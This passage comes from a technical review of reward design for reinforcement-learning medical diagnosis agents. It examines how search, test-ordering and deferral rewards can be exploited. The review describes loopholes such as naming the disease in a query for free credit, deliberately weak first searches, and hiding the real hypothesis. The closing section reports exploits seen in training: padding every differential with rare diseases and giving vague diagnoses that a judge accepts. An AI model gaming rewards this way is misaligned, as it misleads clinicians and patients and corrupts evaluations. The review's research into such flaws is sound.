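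| RareArena | 6.5 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| RareBench | 18.1 | 34.7 | 70.5 |
| Mendeley (not used in training) | 22.2 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| Xinhua Hospital (not used in training) | 20.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 |

On the six collections that supplied training cases, training added an average of 25 points over using the tools without training. On the two new collections, it added 4.5 and 7.5 points. These smaller gains suggest that most of what the agent learned was specific to its training sources.

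Some of that probably reflects the labels' naming conventions, as with the search agent trained on exact match. The test accepts the reference name, with or without certain extra modifiers such as "acute" or "bilateral", but it rejects "fatty liver" when the reference is "hepatic steatosis" unless the source's catalogue links the two.

In the current version, Deep-DxSearch scores 46.3% on the Xinhua rare-disease cases, against 45.1% for MAC, a system in which several language models consult one another. That lead amounts to about ten of the 798 patients and could easily be due to chance. In the first version, the scores were 45.2% and 45.1%, although Deep-DxSearch led more clearly on whether the right disease was in the top five (61.8%, against 54.2% for the next-best system and 51.4% for MAC).

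The first version also gives two quite different results for the same agent on the same new collections. The agent scored 35.1% on Xinhua in the comparison with untrained models and 45.2% in the comparison with other systems. On Mendeley it scored 31.1% and 51.3%, respectively. In any comparison between Deep-DxSearch and a rival, both scores should come from the same set-up, because these gaps of ten and twenty points are larger than most of the leads in question.

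### What the reward and the tools each contribute

The 13.7% gain over training on the outcome alone comes from the current version of the paper. The first version reported gains of 16.7 points for common diseases and 22.1 for rare ones. The outcome-only agent learned a fixed routine of guessing a diagnosis, looking it up, matching patients and answering. With the full reward, the share of cases in which the twenty most similar records included the right diagnosis rose from 25.8% to 60.4%, while it barely improved for the outcome-only agent.

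The outcome-only version in this comparison also dropped the format reward, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to produce answers the program could read.

Zheng and colleagues also removed the agent's resources one after another and retrained it each time. Removing the patient records caused the largest loss, 11.8 points on common diseases and 17.5 on rare ones. Removing the disease profiles caused losses of 1.6 and 1.9 points.

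The value of literature search is less clear. Removing the summarising model lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on common diseases and 5.6 on rare ones, since raw documents filled the agent's limited context with noise. When Zheng and colleagues then removed the literature as well, accuracy recovered by 3.8 and 2.7 points. These results imply that literature search with summaries adds only 1.4 points on common diseases and 2.9 on rare ones. A later table in the paper gives 8.3 points for rare diseases because it adds 5.6 and 2.7, counting the recovery as a second loss. The difference matters in practice because literature search takes 12.6 of the 31.8 seconds the agent needs per case.

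### A database from the same sources as the test

Nearly all the patient records come from the collections that supplied the training cases and most of the test cases. The database leaves out the training and test cases themselves, so a search can't return the case being diagnosed. But other records from the same hospital reflect the same coding habits and mix of patients. MIMIC-IV has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 people, an average of 2.3 each. Unless the split keeps all of one person's admissions together, the database can contain an earlier stay by a test patient.

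To test for near-duplicates, Zheng and colleagues removed the records that most resembled each test case and measured top-1 accuracy again. The table shows the results with BioLORD, the model they use for matching. On its similarity scale, 1 means identical.

| Test set | All records | Without records above 0.90 | Without records above 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, common diseases | 31.0 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
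| PMC-Patients | 43.5 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
| MedDialog | 47.3 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, rare diseases | 34.9 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| RareArena | 31.9 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| RareBench | 71.4 | 64.3 | 60.2 |

They call the effect of the 0.90 cut-off negligible. That is fair for most of the sets but not for RareBench, where accuracy fell 7.1 points after only 1.2% of the database was removed. With a second embedding model, from OpenAI, the drop was 4.2 points. RareBench accuracy still stayed above 60%, so near-copies explain only part of that accuracy.

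Using a similar earlier patient to make a diagnosis is legitimate. Specialists in rare diseases look for such patients, and a hospital with a good archive could do the same. It's unclear how well the agent would work at a hospital without one. The Xinhua test doesn't fully show this, because although the agent had never trained on Xinhua patients, it could search about 5,000 of the hospital's leftover cases during the test.

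### Evidence or just the name

A search reward should pay for evidence that supports the diagnosis. Much of the time it is easier to pay for text that names it. Imagine two documents that an agent might retrieve for the patient with appendicitis:

- **The list** gives forty causes of abdominal pain, one of which is appendicitis.
- **The explanation** describes how pain that starts near the navel settles in the lower right once inflammation reaches the lining of the abdomen. It never uses the word "appendicitis".

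The explanation is more useful for this patient. Deep-DxSearch's search score does not depend on either, because it is calculated from the diseases named in the agent's query, not from the documents the search returns. An agent that already suspects appendicitis can get the full search score by naming it in the query, even if the search finds nothing.

The matching score comes closer to rewarding evidence, since it requires a record of a patient with similar symptoms. But it gives the full reward as soon as the recorded diagnosis is right, however weak the resemblance. In the leukemia case, two of the three findings in the successful query were high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, which are common in people without leukemia. The look-up action, which shows whether a disease's typical symptoms fit the patient, has no reward of its own.

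### C-MIG: does the evidence make the diagnosis more likely?

Miao and colleagues try to reward their agent, C-MIG, for finding documents like the explanation. C-MIG searches much the same literature as Deep-DxSearch, plus health websites, but no patient records. It can search up to three times, and after each search it briefly summarizes what it found. A frozen language model, which training does not change, then estimates how likely the reference diagnosis is, given the case and the new material.

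More exactly, let *a* be the reference diagnosis, made up of *L* tokens. The frozen model's score given some information *I* is

score(*a* | *I*) = (1/*L*) × the sum of log P(each token of *a* | *I* and the tokens before it)

The information gain is the score with the new material minus the score without it. Miao and colleagues found 7,245 training cases in which a document or summary earned credit although searching it for the name of the diagnosis would have given zero. In one case, a 42-year-old man had blood in his stool and a poor diet, and the reference diagnosis was anemia. The agent retrieved a document about tests for hidden blood in stool. The document didn't discuss anemia, but slow bleeding from the gut is a major cause of the condition. The gain was 2.97, which means the average probability per token (a geometric mean) rose by a factor of e^2.97, or about 19.

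The same measure would probably give credit to the explanation and some to the list as well, since a text that contains the word "appendicitis" tends to make a language model more likely to produce that word. The summaries are even more open to this problem because the agent writes them. In a published example, the summary states that the patient's symptoms are consistent with allergic rhinitis, the reference diagnosis. A frozen model that reads this sentence will assign a higher probability to "allergic rhinitis" whether or not the retrieved documents supported it.

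Miao and colleagues defend the measure by showing that, over the 180 steps of training, information gain from the summaries had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of runs whose documents named the diagnosis. But the doubt about the measure concerns naming itself, so a correlation with naming doesn't resolve it. Two quantities that both rise during training will also correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

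The comparison of trained agents is better evidence. One version of a rival agent earned its search reward only when a retrieved document contained the diagnosis. At the end of training, 51.5% of its runs found such a document and 51.8% of its diagnoses were correct. For C-MIG, the figures were 50.8% and 55.8%. C-MIG found such documents slightly less often but was correct more often, which is consistent with it having learned something from its reward besides how to find documents containing the diagnosis.

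#### A reward for improving late

The reward for documents depends on how much the gain grows from one search to the next, so the first search earns nothing by itself. Miao and colleagues saw that an agent could exploit this by starting with a deliberately useless search. They therefore set the reward to zero unless the first search raises the likelihood of the diagnosis, though this blocks only the simplest version of the exploit.

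Suppose an agent makes two searches, and the frozen model scores the reference diagnosis at −3.0 before either one. The middle columns show the score with the documents from each search.

| Run | After the first search | After the second search | Document reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best document at once | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly useful, then the best | −2.9 | −0.5 | 0.49 |
| Useless, then the best | −3.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

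In the middle run, the first gain is 0.1 and the second is 2.4. The reward formula puts the difference of 2.3 through the tanh function, which gives 0.98, and divides the result by the number of searches, two. The run that found the best document on its first search gets nothing, because its second gain was smaller than its first. The formula therefore favours an agent that searches slightly less well than it could at first. Miao and colleagues report no agent that learned to do this. They wanted to reward later searches because, without a strong reward, models tended to settle for a single search.

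Under C-MIG, a wrong diagnosis cannot outscore a correct one in the same format, as the Deep-DxSearch weights allow. With three searches, the document reward stays below 0.67 and the summary reward is at most 0.1, so together they add less than the 1 earned by a correct diagnosis.

#### How much it helps

The next table gives C-MIG's results as the mean of exact-match accuracy and the ICD-10 score. "New sets" is the average over the three test sets that supplied no training cases.

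| Model | MedDDx-Plus (source of the training cases) | New sets | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B agent, reward for the final answer only | 57.1 | 12.1 | 23.3 |
| 7B agent, also rewarded if documents contain the diagnosis | 58.9 | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| 7B agent, C-MIG | 63.0 | 15.2 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no training on these labels | 32.5 | 21.8 | 24.5 |

C-MIG's lead over the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes entirely from the data set it trained on, and it is well behind on the new sets. Its lead over the agent rewarded for finding the name is also smaller on the new sets, at 0.6 points compared with 4.1 on familiar cases.

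The frozen model doesn't need much medical knowledge. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter scorer with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the smaller C-MIG agent's overall average only from 24.7 to 25.2, and a specialized medical model of the same size did no better. When the agent scored itself, the average fell to 21.3, probably because its scoring changed during training. Scoring added only 3.4% to the time for each training step, but the method also encourages longer runs, which increased total training time from 3.7 to 4.8 hours.

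A wrong reference diagnosis remains a problem. If the hospital recorded appendicitis for a patient with Crohn's disease, information gain rewards the agent for finding documents that make appendicitis look more likely. The agent then learns to collect evidence for the wrong diagnosis, which is arguably worse than just repeating it.

### Checking the steps of the argument

Likelihood is an indirect way to tell whether evidence supports an answer or only names it. Specifying in advance what evidence an answer needs is more direct. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14,000 general-knowledge questions built from linked facts in Wikipedia.

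One of their questions asks for the dynasty of the father of the man who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. Answering it takes three facts: who the ruler was, who his father was, and which dynasty the father belonged to. In one run, the agent retrieved passages for the ruler and the dynasty but not for the family link. Three possible rewards treat this differently:

- **Answer match** gives full credit once a retrieved passage contains the right answer, whether or not the passage has anything to do with the question.
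- **Coverage** gives credit for each fact found, here 2/3.
- **Coverage with dependencies** gives credit for a fact only if the agent also has the facts that it rests on. The dynasty doesn't count without the family link, so the score is 1/3.

Neither coverage score would count the list of forty causes, and both could give credit for the explanation if somebody had marked its content as necessary. Wikidata supplied the links between facts for these questions. The obstacle in medicine is that a physician would have to decide which findings establish appendicitis in a particular patient, and a second physician might choose others.

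Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of rewarding searches. A whole-run bonus adds the search score to the final reward, so GRPO spreads it over everything the agent wrote. Local credit is added to the usual advantage for the run, but only for the words of the query that found the evidence. The program calculates this credit by comparing a search with the searches made at the same step in other attempts at the question.

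| Training of a 4-billion-parameter agent | Average F1 on seven test sets |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 51.3 |
| Coverage, whole-run bonus | 52.6 |
| Coverage with dependencies, whole-run bonus | 52.8 |
| Coverage with dependencies, local credit | 53.0 |
| Answer match, local credit | 53.5 |
| Coverage, local credit | 54.3 |
| Coverage, local credit shuffled between attempts | 52.2 |

Local credit for coverage did best. Shuffling the credit, so that a search received the credit earned by a search in another attempt, removed most of the gain. The stricter rule about dependencies did not help local credit, perhaps because it delays credit for a useful search until a later search fills in the missing link.

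More surprisingly, answer match scored less than a point below coverage, so on these questions a reward for finding the name worked nearly as well as a reward for evidence. The gap was wider on questions that needed several facts, as diagnosis usually does.

Coverage rewards raised the share of necessary facts found from 27.5% to 32.0% on 1,200 separate questions. But when the two agents had found the same share of the facts, the one trained with coverage rewards was not consistently better at answering. The improvement came from gathering more evidence, with little sign that the agent used the evidence better. A diagnostic agent trained this way might collect more of the relevant facts for a doctor and still misinterpret them.

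### Which search gets the credit

The success of local credit seems to contradict a result from Miao and colleagues. When they assigned C-MIG's document reward to individual search rounds, their 7-billion-parameter agent collapsed to an overall average of 2.4, compared with 25.8 when the same reward applied to the whole run. Their 3-billion-parameter agent lost only 1.3 points.

The most likely explanation is noise in the measure of each search. Huang and colleagues count passages by a yes-or-no check of whether each is among those needed, and they still apply the advantage from the final answer to every word. A change in a language model's likelihood is a much noisier measure of a single search, though adding up the changes over a run reduces some of the noise. Crediting searches individually probably helps only when each search can be measured reliably.

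In *RICE-PO*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) get a more reliable measure by trying alternatives. They pick the queries the agent was least certain about, return to the point just before each one, and have the agent reason and write a query again several times. They run every version through the search engine and score the results by NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents lead the first ten results. If the original query scores 0.6 and three alternatives each score 0.2, the average of the four is 0.3, and the original gets credit for being 0.3 above it.

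The reasoning that led to a query shares this credit only if the early difference lasts. If later searches bring all four versions to 0.7, the good first query made no difference in the end, so the reasoning behind it gets only the ordinary advantage for the run. This method beat other forms of group-based reinforcement learning on two collections of search tasks, BRIGHT and BEIR.

Such a score can reward documents that support the diagnosis or documents that merely name it, depending on how relevance was judged. BRIGHT deliberately includes documents whose connection to the question takes some reasoning to see, so the explanation of abdominal pain could count as relevant there. A diagnostic version would need similar judgements for each patient. Counting a document as relevant whenever it contains the reference diagnosis would be quicker, but it would again reward documents for naming the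 diagnosis.

All of these methods train the agent but not the search engine. If the patient database returns misleading records for a sensible query and the diagnosis is wrong, GRPO makes that query less likely. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training the search engine too. Their method, BRIDGE, trains it to rank documents higher when they make the reference answer more likely.

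Suppose the search engine gives two patient records weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent gives the reference diagnosis a probability of 0.1 after reading the first and 0.6 after reading the second. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Reversing the weights would raise it to 0.50, so training gives the more helpful record more weight. Xiao and colleagues found that improving the search engine before the agent helped more than improving it afterwards. With both trained together, BRIDGE had the best average accuracy on five medical question-answering benchmarks.

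BRIDGE has the same weakness as C-MIG, since a record labelled "appendicitis" can make that answer more likely even if its patient has little in common with the current one. The search engine ranks records without access to the answer, which reduces the problem. But it could still learn to favour records of the diseases most common among the training labels, and an agent reading those records would repeatedly see the common diagnosis confirmed.

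## Rewarding the choice of questions and tests

Unlike a literature search, which takes only a few seconds of the patient's time, a test can cost money, require a blood draw, expose the patient to radiation or mean hours of waiting. An agent that orders tests therefore has to learn which ones are worth doing and when to stop. A reward based only on the final diagnosis gives it little information about either.

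### Which test helped

As the earlier thyroid test example showed, standard GRPO gives a pointless test in a successful run as much credit as the decisive one. It also penalizes good tests in failed runs. If an agent rightly orders a CT scan but misreads it and diagnoses gastroenteritis, ordering the scan gets the same negative advantage as every other step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* deals with this by crediting each request for clinical information separately, according to how much the answer adds. The credit applies only during training. Evaluation uses a separate reward, so an agent can't raise its evaluation score merely by collecting more of this credit.

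*PCQC* (2026) describes two broad ways to credit a single step. One estimates the step's value from what happens afterwards, for example by continuing several times from the same point. The other rewards the information the step revealed.

*CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. It finds points where the policy is uncertain and compares the chosen action with the alternatives, such as another test, much as RICE-PO does for search queries. It runs short continuations from each action and scores them for correctness, number of tests, cost and requests that the environment can't fulfil. On MIMIC-IV and two outside data sets, the method improved accuracy and reduced both the number and the cost of tests.

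*ProMed* (2025) applies the second approach to questions for the patient. A language model checks which facts the conversation has established, and each question earns credit for the new facts it reveals, weighted by their importance. A fact's importance is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to each possible set of other facts. Suppose a doctor's chance of the right diagnosis is 20% with neither of two facts, 50% with the migrating pain, 30% with the fever and 80% with both. The pain adds 30 percentage points on its own and 50 when the fever is already known, so its Shapley value is 40 points. The same calculation gives the fever 20 points.

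- The pain adds 0.3 alone and 0.5 after the fever, an average of 0.4.
- The fever adds 0.1 alone and 0.3 after the pain, an average of 0.2.

The agent therefore earns twice as much for asking where the pain started as for asking about fever, whichever it asks first.

Such credit can be noisy, as C-MIG's collapse under search-by-search credit showed, but it does not always cause a large loss. Miao and colleagues ran the same comparison with IGPO, which rewards each turn for raising the policy's own probability of the right answer, and found that crediting whole runs instead of turns gained only about 0.2 points.

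### DiagAgent: agreement with the recorded tests

Qiu and colleagues use a simpler rule and compare the agent's tests with a reference list. The full reward is

reward = diagnosis + 0.5 × test agreement + turn bonus

The diagnosis term is 1 or 0. Test agreement is the F1 score between the tests the agent ordered and those in the reference work-up. A language model matches the test names. The turn bonus is 0.1 if the agent finishes within twelve turns. An agent that finishes in three turns earns the same bonus as one that takes twelve, although the paper presents the bonus as a reward for using fewer turns. The F1 score is what discourages extra tests.

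Suppose the patient with appendicitis is a young woman, and the reference work-up consists of a blood count and a CT scan.

| Tests ordered | Diagnosis | F1 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood count, CT | Appendicitis | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Pregnancy test, blood count, CT | Appendicitis | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Blood count, ultrasound | Appendicitis | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Blood count, CT | Gastroenteritis | 1.00 | 0.60 |

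A wrong diagnosis can't outscore a right one, which avoids the problem with the Deep-DxSearch weights. The second row is more worrying. Most emergency doctors would insist on the pregnancy test to rule out an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill, but the reference work-up may well omit it even if the hospital did the test. DeepSeek-v3 built the reference work-ups by picking the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and dropping routine ones, so it could easily have left out a test that excluded some other disease.

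If three attempts follow the first row and one follows the second, the 0.10 difference in reward becomes an advantage of −1.73 for the attempt with the pregnancy test. As the agent improves, groups in which every diagnosis is right become more common, and in those groups the agent learns almost entirely from test agreement.

This test reward improved F1 far more than diagnostic accuracy. The more detailed results for the 7-billion-parameter model also show how its behavior changed.

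| Training | Average turns | Precision of tests | Recall of tests | F1 | Diagnostic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short SFT | 8.4 | 33.0 | 47.2 | 35.4 | 36.1% |
| SFT, then diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 37.1 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 60.4% |
| SFT, then diagnosis and test rewards | 5.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 61.5% |

(The running text of the same paper gives a rise in F1 from 32.8 to 46.9 and in accuracy from 59.4% to 60.8%. The conclusion is the same with either set.)

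With the diagnosis reward alone, the agent became far more accurate, though it took nearly half as many turns and ordered fewer of the reference tests. This reward gave it no incentive to gather more evidence than it needed to name the disease. In DiagGym it may need little, because the simulator has access to the recorded diagnosis when it generates each result. Adding the test reward brought recall of the reference tests back to its level after SFT, with higher precision than after SFT.

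### MedAction: a record is not an ideal work-up

Hsu and colleagues object to the reference list because a case report includes only the tests that somebody ran and chose to write down. Some were redundant, some were for planning treatment, and sensible tests may be missing. Their model comparison suggests that agreement with such a list tracks correct diagnosis only loosely. On the 300 rare-disease cases, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5.4 had almost the same F1 for tests (0.50 and 0.49), but o3-mini diagnosed 67% correctly and GPT-5.4 82%.

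They therefore credit a documented test only if the agent's leading hypothesis does not then move further from the reference diagnosis in PrimeKG, the disease graph. Let *A* be the set of tests ordered, *M* the set documented in the report, and *K* the ordered tests that pass this check. Then

test reward = |*K* ∩ *M*| / |*A* ∪ *M*|

Suppose the report documents a blood count, a urine test, a CT scan and, in preparation for surgery, a chest X-ray and an electrocardiogram. The example below shows how the agent works, using invented distances.

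| Test ordered | Leading hypothesis before the result | Leading hypothesis after it | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood count | Gastroenteritis (3 links away) | Diverticulitis (2) | Yes |
| Urine test | Diverticulitis (2) | Kidney infection (4) | No, moved away |
| Ultrasound | Kidney infection (4) | Kidney infection (4) | No, not documented |
| CT scan | Kidney infection (4) | Appendicitis (0) | Yes |

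The agent ordered four tests, including an undocumented ultrasound, so the union of ordered and documented tests contains six. Plain overlap would give 3/6 = 0.50, while the gated reward gives 2/6 = 0.33. Without the ultrasound, the gated reward would have been 2/5 = 0.40. Hsu and colleagues correctly state that an undocumented test carries no explicit penalty, but it still enlarges the denominator.

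The complete reward adds 1 for a correct diagnosis and up to 0.1 for correct formatting. It caps the test reward at 0.4 and subtracts a little when the agent orders the same test again under another name. A correct diagnosis therefore always scores higher than a wrong one here too.

| Test reward | Accuracy on MedR-Bench | Accuracy on the 300 rare-disease cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 64% |
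| Plain overlap | 75% | 73% |
| Gated by hypothesis | 77% | 73% |

Rewarding tests clearly helped in this environment, by six to nine points. The effect was larger than in DiagAgent, perhaps because requesting a test that the report doesn't document wastes one of only eight turns here, so learning what reports usually contain is directly useful. The extra two points from the gate are within the variation between evaluation runs. Hsu and colleagues also chose the cap of 0.4 because it worked best on MedR-Bench, the only one of the two sets where the gate improved the score.

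The gate's main effect was on what happened after each test:

| Movement of the leading hypothesis after the result | Plain overlap | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer to the reference | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| No change in distance | 50.1% | 60.3% |
| Further from the reference | 15.2% | 4.6% |

The share of tests that moved the agent further from the correct diagnosis fell from 15.2% to 4.6%, but the share that moved it closer hardly changed. Nearly all the difference went to tests that left the distance unchanged. The agent therefore mostly learned to take fewer steps in the wrong direction, and possibly to revise its diagnosis less often.

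That second possibility matters because the gate passes hypotheses that don't change. An agent that reports "gastroenteritis" on every turn until the last passes every time, and can still earn the diagnosis reward by switching at the end. Hsu and colleagues had a good reason to let unchanged hypotheses pass. An agent that is right from the start can't get any closer, and rewarding only improvement would encourage it to keep switching. They don't report an agent that hid its real hypothesis, and accuracy didn't fall. But doctors should also sometimes move away from the correct diagnosis. If an early scan misses appendicitis, a careful doctor will lower its probability, and the gate counts that against the test.

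In the worked example, ordering the urine test was reasonable, but the test lost its credit because the agent misread the result. The gate can't distinguish choosing a poor test from misreading the result of a good one.

### TrustMed-RL: less credit for a lucky guess

DiagAgent and MedAction add points for tests, so an agent can earn some even with the wrong diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues multiply instead. If *d* is the credit for the diagnosis and *c* is the share of the case's image records for which the agent has obtained the specialist's report, then

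reward = *d* × (0.10 + 0.90√*c*)

For a fully credited diagnosis in a case with four such records:

| Reports obtained | Reward | Added by the last report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The agent gets no reward for a wrong diagnosis, however many reports it requested first, so it can't collect reward just by ordering scans. Looking at the raw image doesn't count toward the reward, and neither does requesting the same report a second time.

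Ordinary GRPO would undo much of the multiplier's effect in the groups where lucky guesses matter most, because it rescales rewards within each group. Suppose one of nine attempts guesses correctly with no reports (reward 0.10) and the other eight are wrong after some tests (reward 0). Dividing by the standard deviation gives the guess an advantage of +2.83, the same as a fully investigated diagnosis would get in its place. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by never dividing by less than 0.125, which lowers the guess's advantage to +0.71 and leaves the investigated diagnosis at +2.83.

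After reinforcement learning, the agent obtained 73% of the available test findings, up from 57% after imitation. When a correct diagnosis counts only if the agent obtained at least half of the test evidence, about one in eight of its correct diagnoses are excluded, down from nearly one in four after imitation. The published ablations don't remove the coverage multiplier, so we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused. The longer budgets and the rest of the training may have contributed.

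The multiplier also counts only records with images, so a blood count by itself adds nothing to it. It counts all of these records equally, whether the image was decisive or incidental.

#### Handing the case to a human

An agent in TrustMed-RL can also decline to diagnose. Zhan and colleagues label some cases "out of knowledge" because two sizes of a general model, with and without literature search, failed to diagnose them even when given complete evidence. The rewards for these and other endings are:

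| How the run ends | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Deferral on an out-of-knowledge case | 0.15, rising to 0.45 over the first third of training |
| Deferral on any other case | −0.05 |
| Wrong diagnosis after some tests | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis with no tests | −0.05 |
| Corrupted image detected, with a correct reason | 0.90 |
| Corrupted image detected, with a wrong or missing reason | 0.65 |
| False alarm about an image | −0.10 |
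| Diagnosis after accepting a corrupted image | −0.10 |

A policy that defers every case would earn little reward. Out-of-knowledge cases make up 15% of the training mix, so even at the highest rate the policy would average 0.15 × 0.45 − 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.03.

More troublingly, the second and third rows show that the reward can favour guessing over asking for help. On an ordinary case, an agent that has run its tests and has no idea what is wrong loses 0.05 by asking for help and nothing by naming a disease at random. Even on a case that it recognises as outside its knowledge, a diagnosis made with full evidence and a 50% chance of being right is worth more than the 0.45 for deferring. This may be a reasonable way to prevent excessive caution in a research benchmark. In a hospital, however, a confident wrong diagnosis is usually worse than an unnecessary referral, yet this reward scores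 the referral lower.

#### Rejecting corrupted images

Zhan and colleagues corrupt the evidence by replacing the image the agent ordered with one of the wrong kind (such as an ultrasound instead of a CT scan) or the wrong part of the body. The safe response is to notice the error and hand the case to a clinician.

The reward strongly favours flagging suspicious images. If diagnosing from a clean image earns 0.30 on average, flagging an image gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that it is corrupted is above about 29%. Yet detection got worse during reinforcement learning. The agent caught 82.2% of images of the wrong kind, down from 92.2% after imitation learning, and 52.6% of images of the wrong body part, down from 73.3%. False alarms also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, so the agent seems to have become less likely to flag images in general.

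Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training relied heavily on images with both faults. This is consistent with the reward, which gives the full 0.90 for naming either fault, so an agent that always notices the easier one never has to practise noticing the harder one. They also caution that the two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable, because agents that order different images face different corruptions. Still, directly rewarding a safety behaviour with 0.90 failed to preserve it.

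### Too few tests, or too many

The diagnosis reward alone pushed DiagAgent towards fewer tests. In TrustMed-RL, the agent's use of examinations, tests, consultations and searches rose from 10.2 turns per case after imitation to 17.8, out of a permitted 20. The number of actions that revealed anything new about the patient rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Some of the additional turns went on literature searches, which don't count as revealing patient facts, but many of the others must have yielded nothing.

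An agent that stops testing too early risks premature closure, while one that never stops will eventually find a harmless abnormality that someone has to investigate, perhaps with an invasive procedure. The right number of tests depends on the burden each one places on the patient, which none of the three rewards includes. DiagAgent's F1 score, for example, treats an unnecessary biopsy the same as an unnecessary urine test.

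Money is the easiest cost to add. Hsu and colleagues priced the tests in 100 cases using American Medicare fees. Their trained agent spent $1,011 per case, while o3-mini spent $1,162 and was less accurate. The untrained model spent $841, but it stopped sooner and was much less accurate. This is encouraging for an agent whose reward didn't include price, though it doesn't show that the agent had to spend $1,011 to be as accurate as it was.

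*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did put test costs in the reward. Diagnostic performance stayed about the same and the average cost per patient fell significantly. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) states the trade-off as a formula:

objective = 1 / (rank of the right diagnosis) − λ × (sum of the test costs)

Each test's cost is a fraction of the most expensive test's cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.2, ordering the most expensive test lowers the reward by 0.2. The test is worth ordering if it would move the right diagnosis from second place to first, which adds 0.5, but not from fifth to fourth, which adds 0.05.

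However, penalizing tests for their cost without also weighting errors by their harm could make an agent more dangerous. Suppose a woman's abdominal pain has a 95% chance of a harmless cause and a 5% chance of being an ectopic pregnancy, and a perfect test would settle it. If every correct diagnosis earns 1 and every error 0, the test raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 1.00, so with a penalty of 0.1 per test, the agent should skip it. If missing an ectopic pregnancy counted as twenty ordinary errors, testing instead of assuming a harmless cause would gain 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, ten times the penalty. An agent trained with the test penalty but without the harm weighting would look efficient, and the ectopic pregnancies it missed would barely lower its average accuracy.

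DiagAgent's F1 also doesn't account for delay. It compares sets, so the agent gets the same score whether it orders the decisive test first or fifth. In the case of the ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which DiagAgent diagnosed correctly without calling a surgeon, that order could decide whether the patient lived. When TrustMed-RL compares decisions, it discounts the outcome by 1% for each remaining step, so ten extra steps reduce its value by about 10%, but the discount is the same for a patient in shock as for one with a year-old rash.

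### Choosing tests by expected information

An agent can also choose tests without any training on rewards. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, present ACTMED, which uses an existing language model to imagine the results of each test before anyone orders it:

1. The model estimates the probability that the patient has a particular disease.
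2. For each available test, it generates several plausible results.
3. It estimates the disease probability again for each imagined result.
4. ACTMED picks the test with the largest expected shift in probability, and a clinician reviews the choice.
5. The real result joins the record, and the process repeats.

The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, it is

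*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

The earlier patient has a 30% chance of appendicitis, and a CT scan detects 80% of cases with a 10% false-positive rate. A positive scan raises the probability to 77% and a negative one lowers it to 9%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the expected information gain is 0.24 nats. A blood count that is abnormal in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 50% of those without has an expected gain of 0.04 nats.

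By this measure the scan should come first, but doctors start with the blood count because it is quick, cheap and free of radiation. ACTMED's formula allows for this by dividing the expected shift by the logarithm of the test's cost. A $400 scan therefore counts as only twice as expensive as a $20 blood count, and it still scores much higher. The experiments gave every test the same cost, because setting realistic costs would have required clinicians' input.

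Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED on about 1,000 patients in three data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about kidney disease, hepatitis C or diabetes. With three tests per patient, ACTMED was more accurate on hepatitis C and diabetes than the same model choosing tests by its own reasoning. It also beat the model given every test result, presumably because the model handles irrelevant results badly. When the model chose tests by its own reasoning, it picked nearly the same three for every diabetes patient.

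Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of ACTMED's decisions reasonable. They made 450 judgements but reviewed only 90 decisions, because all five assessed each one.

This method has no training reward for the agent to exploit and no recorded work-up for it to copy. A clinician can see why the system proposes a test and disagree. However, every choice depends on the model's simulated results and probabilities, and weaker models produced poor ones. The method is also slow, since ten simulated results for each of ten tests would require a hundred new probability estimates for one choice. Nobody has yet shown that it works when the agent must choose among hundreds of diseases and read free-text scan reports.

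Like the trained agents, ACTMED can stop without testing for an unlikely disease. It orders another test only if the expected shift is large compared with what it would take to bring the probability near or past 50%. For a disease with a probability of 5%, even a perfect test has an expected shift of only 0.20, below the minimum of 0.27 at the middle setting in the experiments. ACTMED would therefore stop without ordering a pregnancy test for the woman with a 5% chance of an ectopic pregnancy.

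## Finding and fixing policies that exploit the reward

Most of the loopholes described so far come from analyzing published reward formulas, and the developers reported no agent that used them. Others appeared during training.

### Answers that fit every patient

Hua and colleagues describe two exploits that emerged while they trained their pathology agent. Models learned to append rare diseases to the list of possible diagnoses in every case, and some lists contained diseases the patient couldn't have because of their sex. Models also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them for many different diseases.

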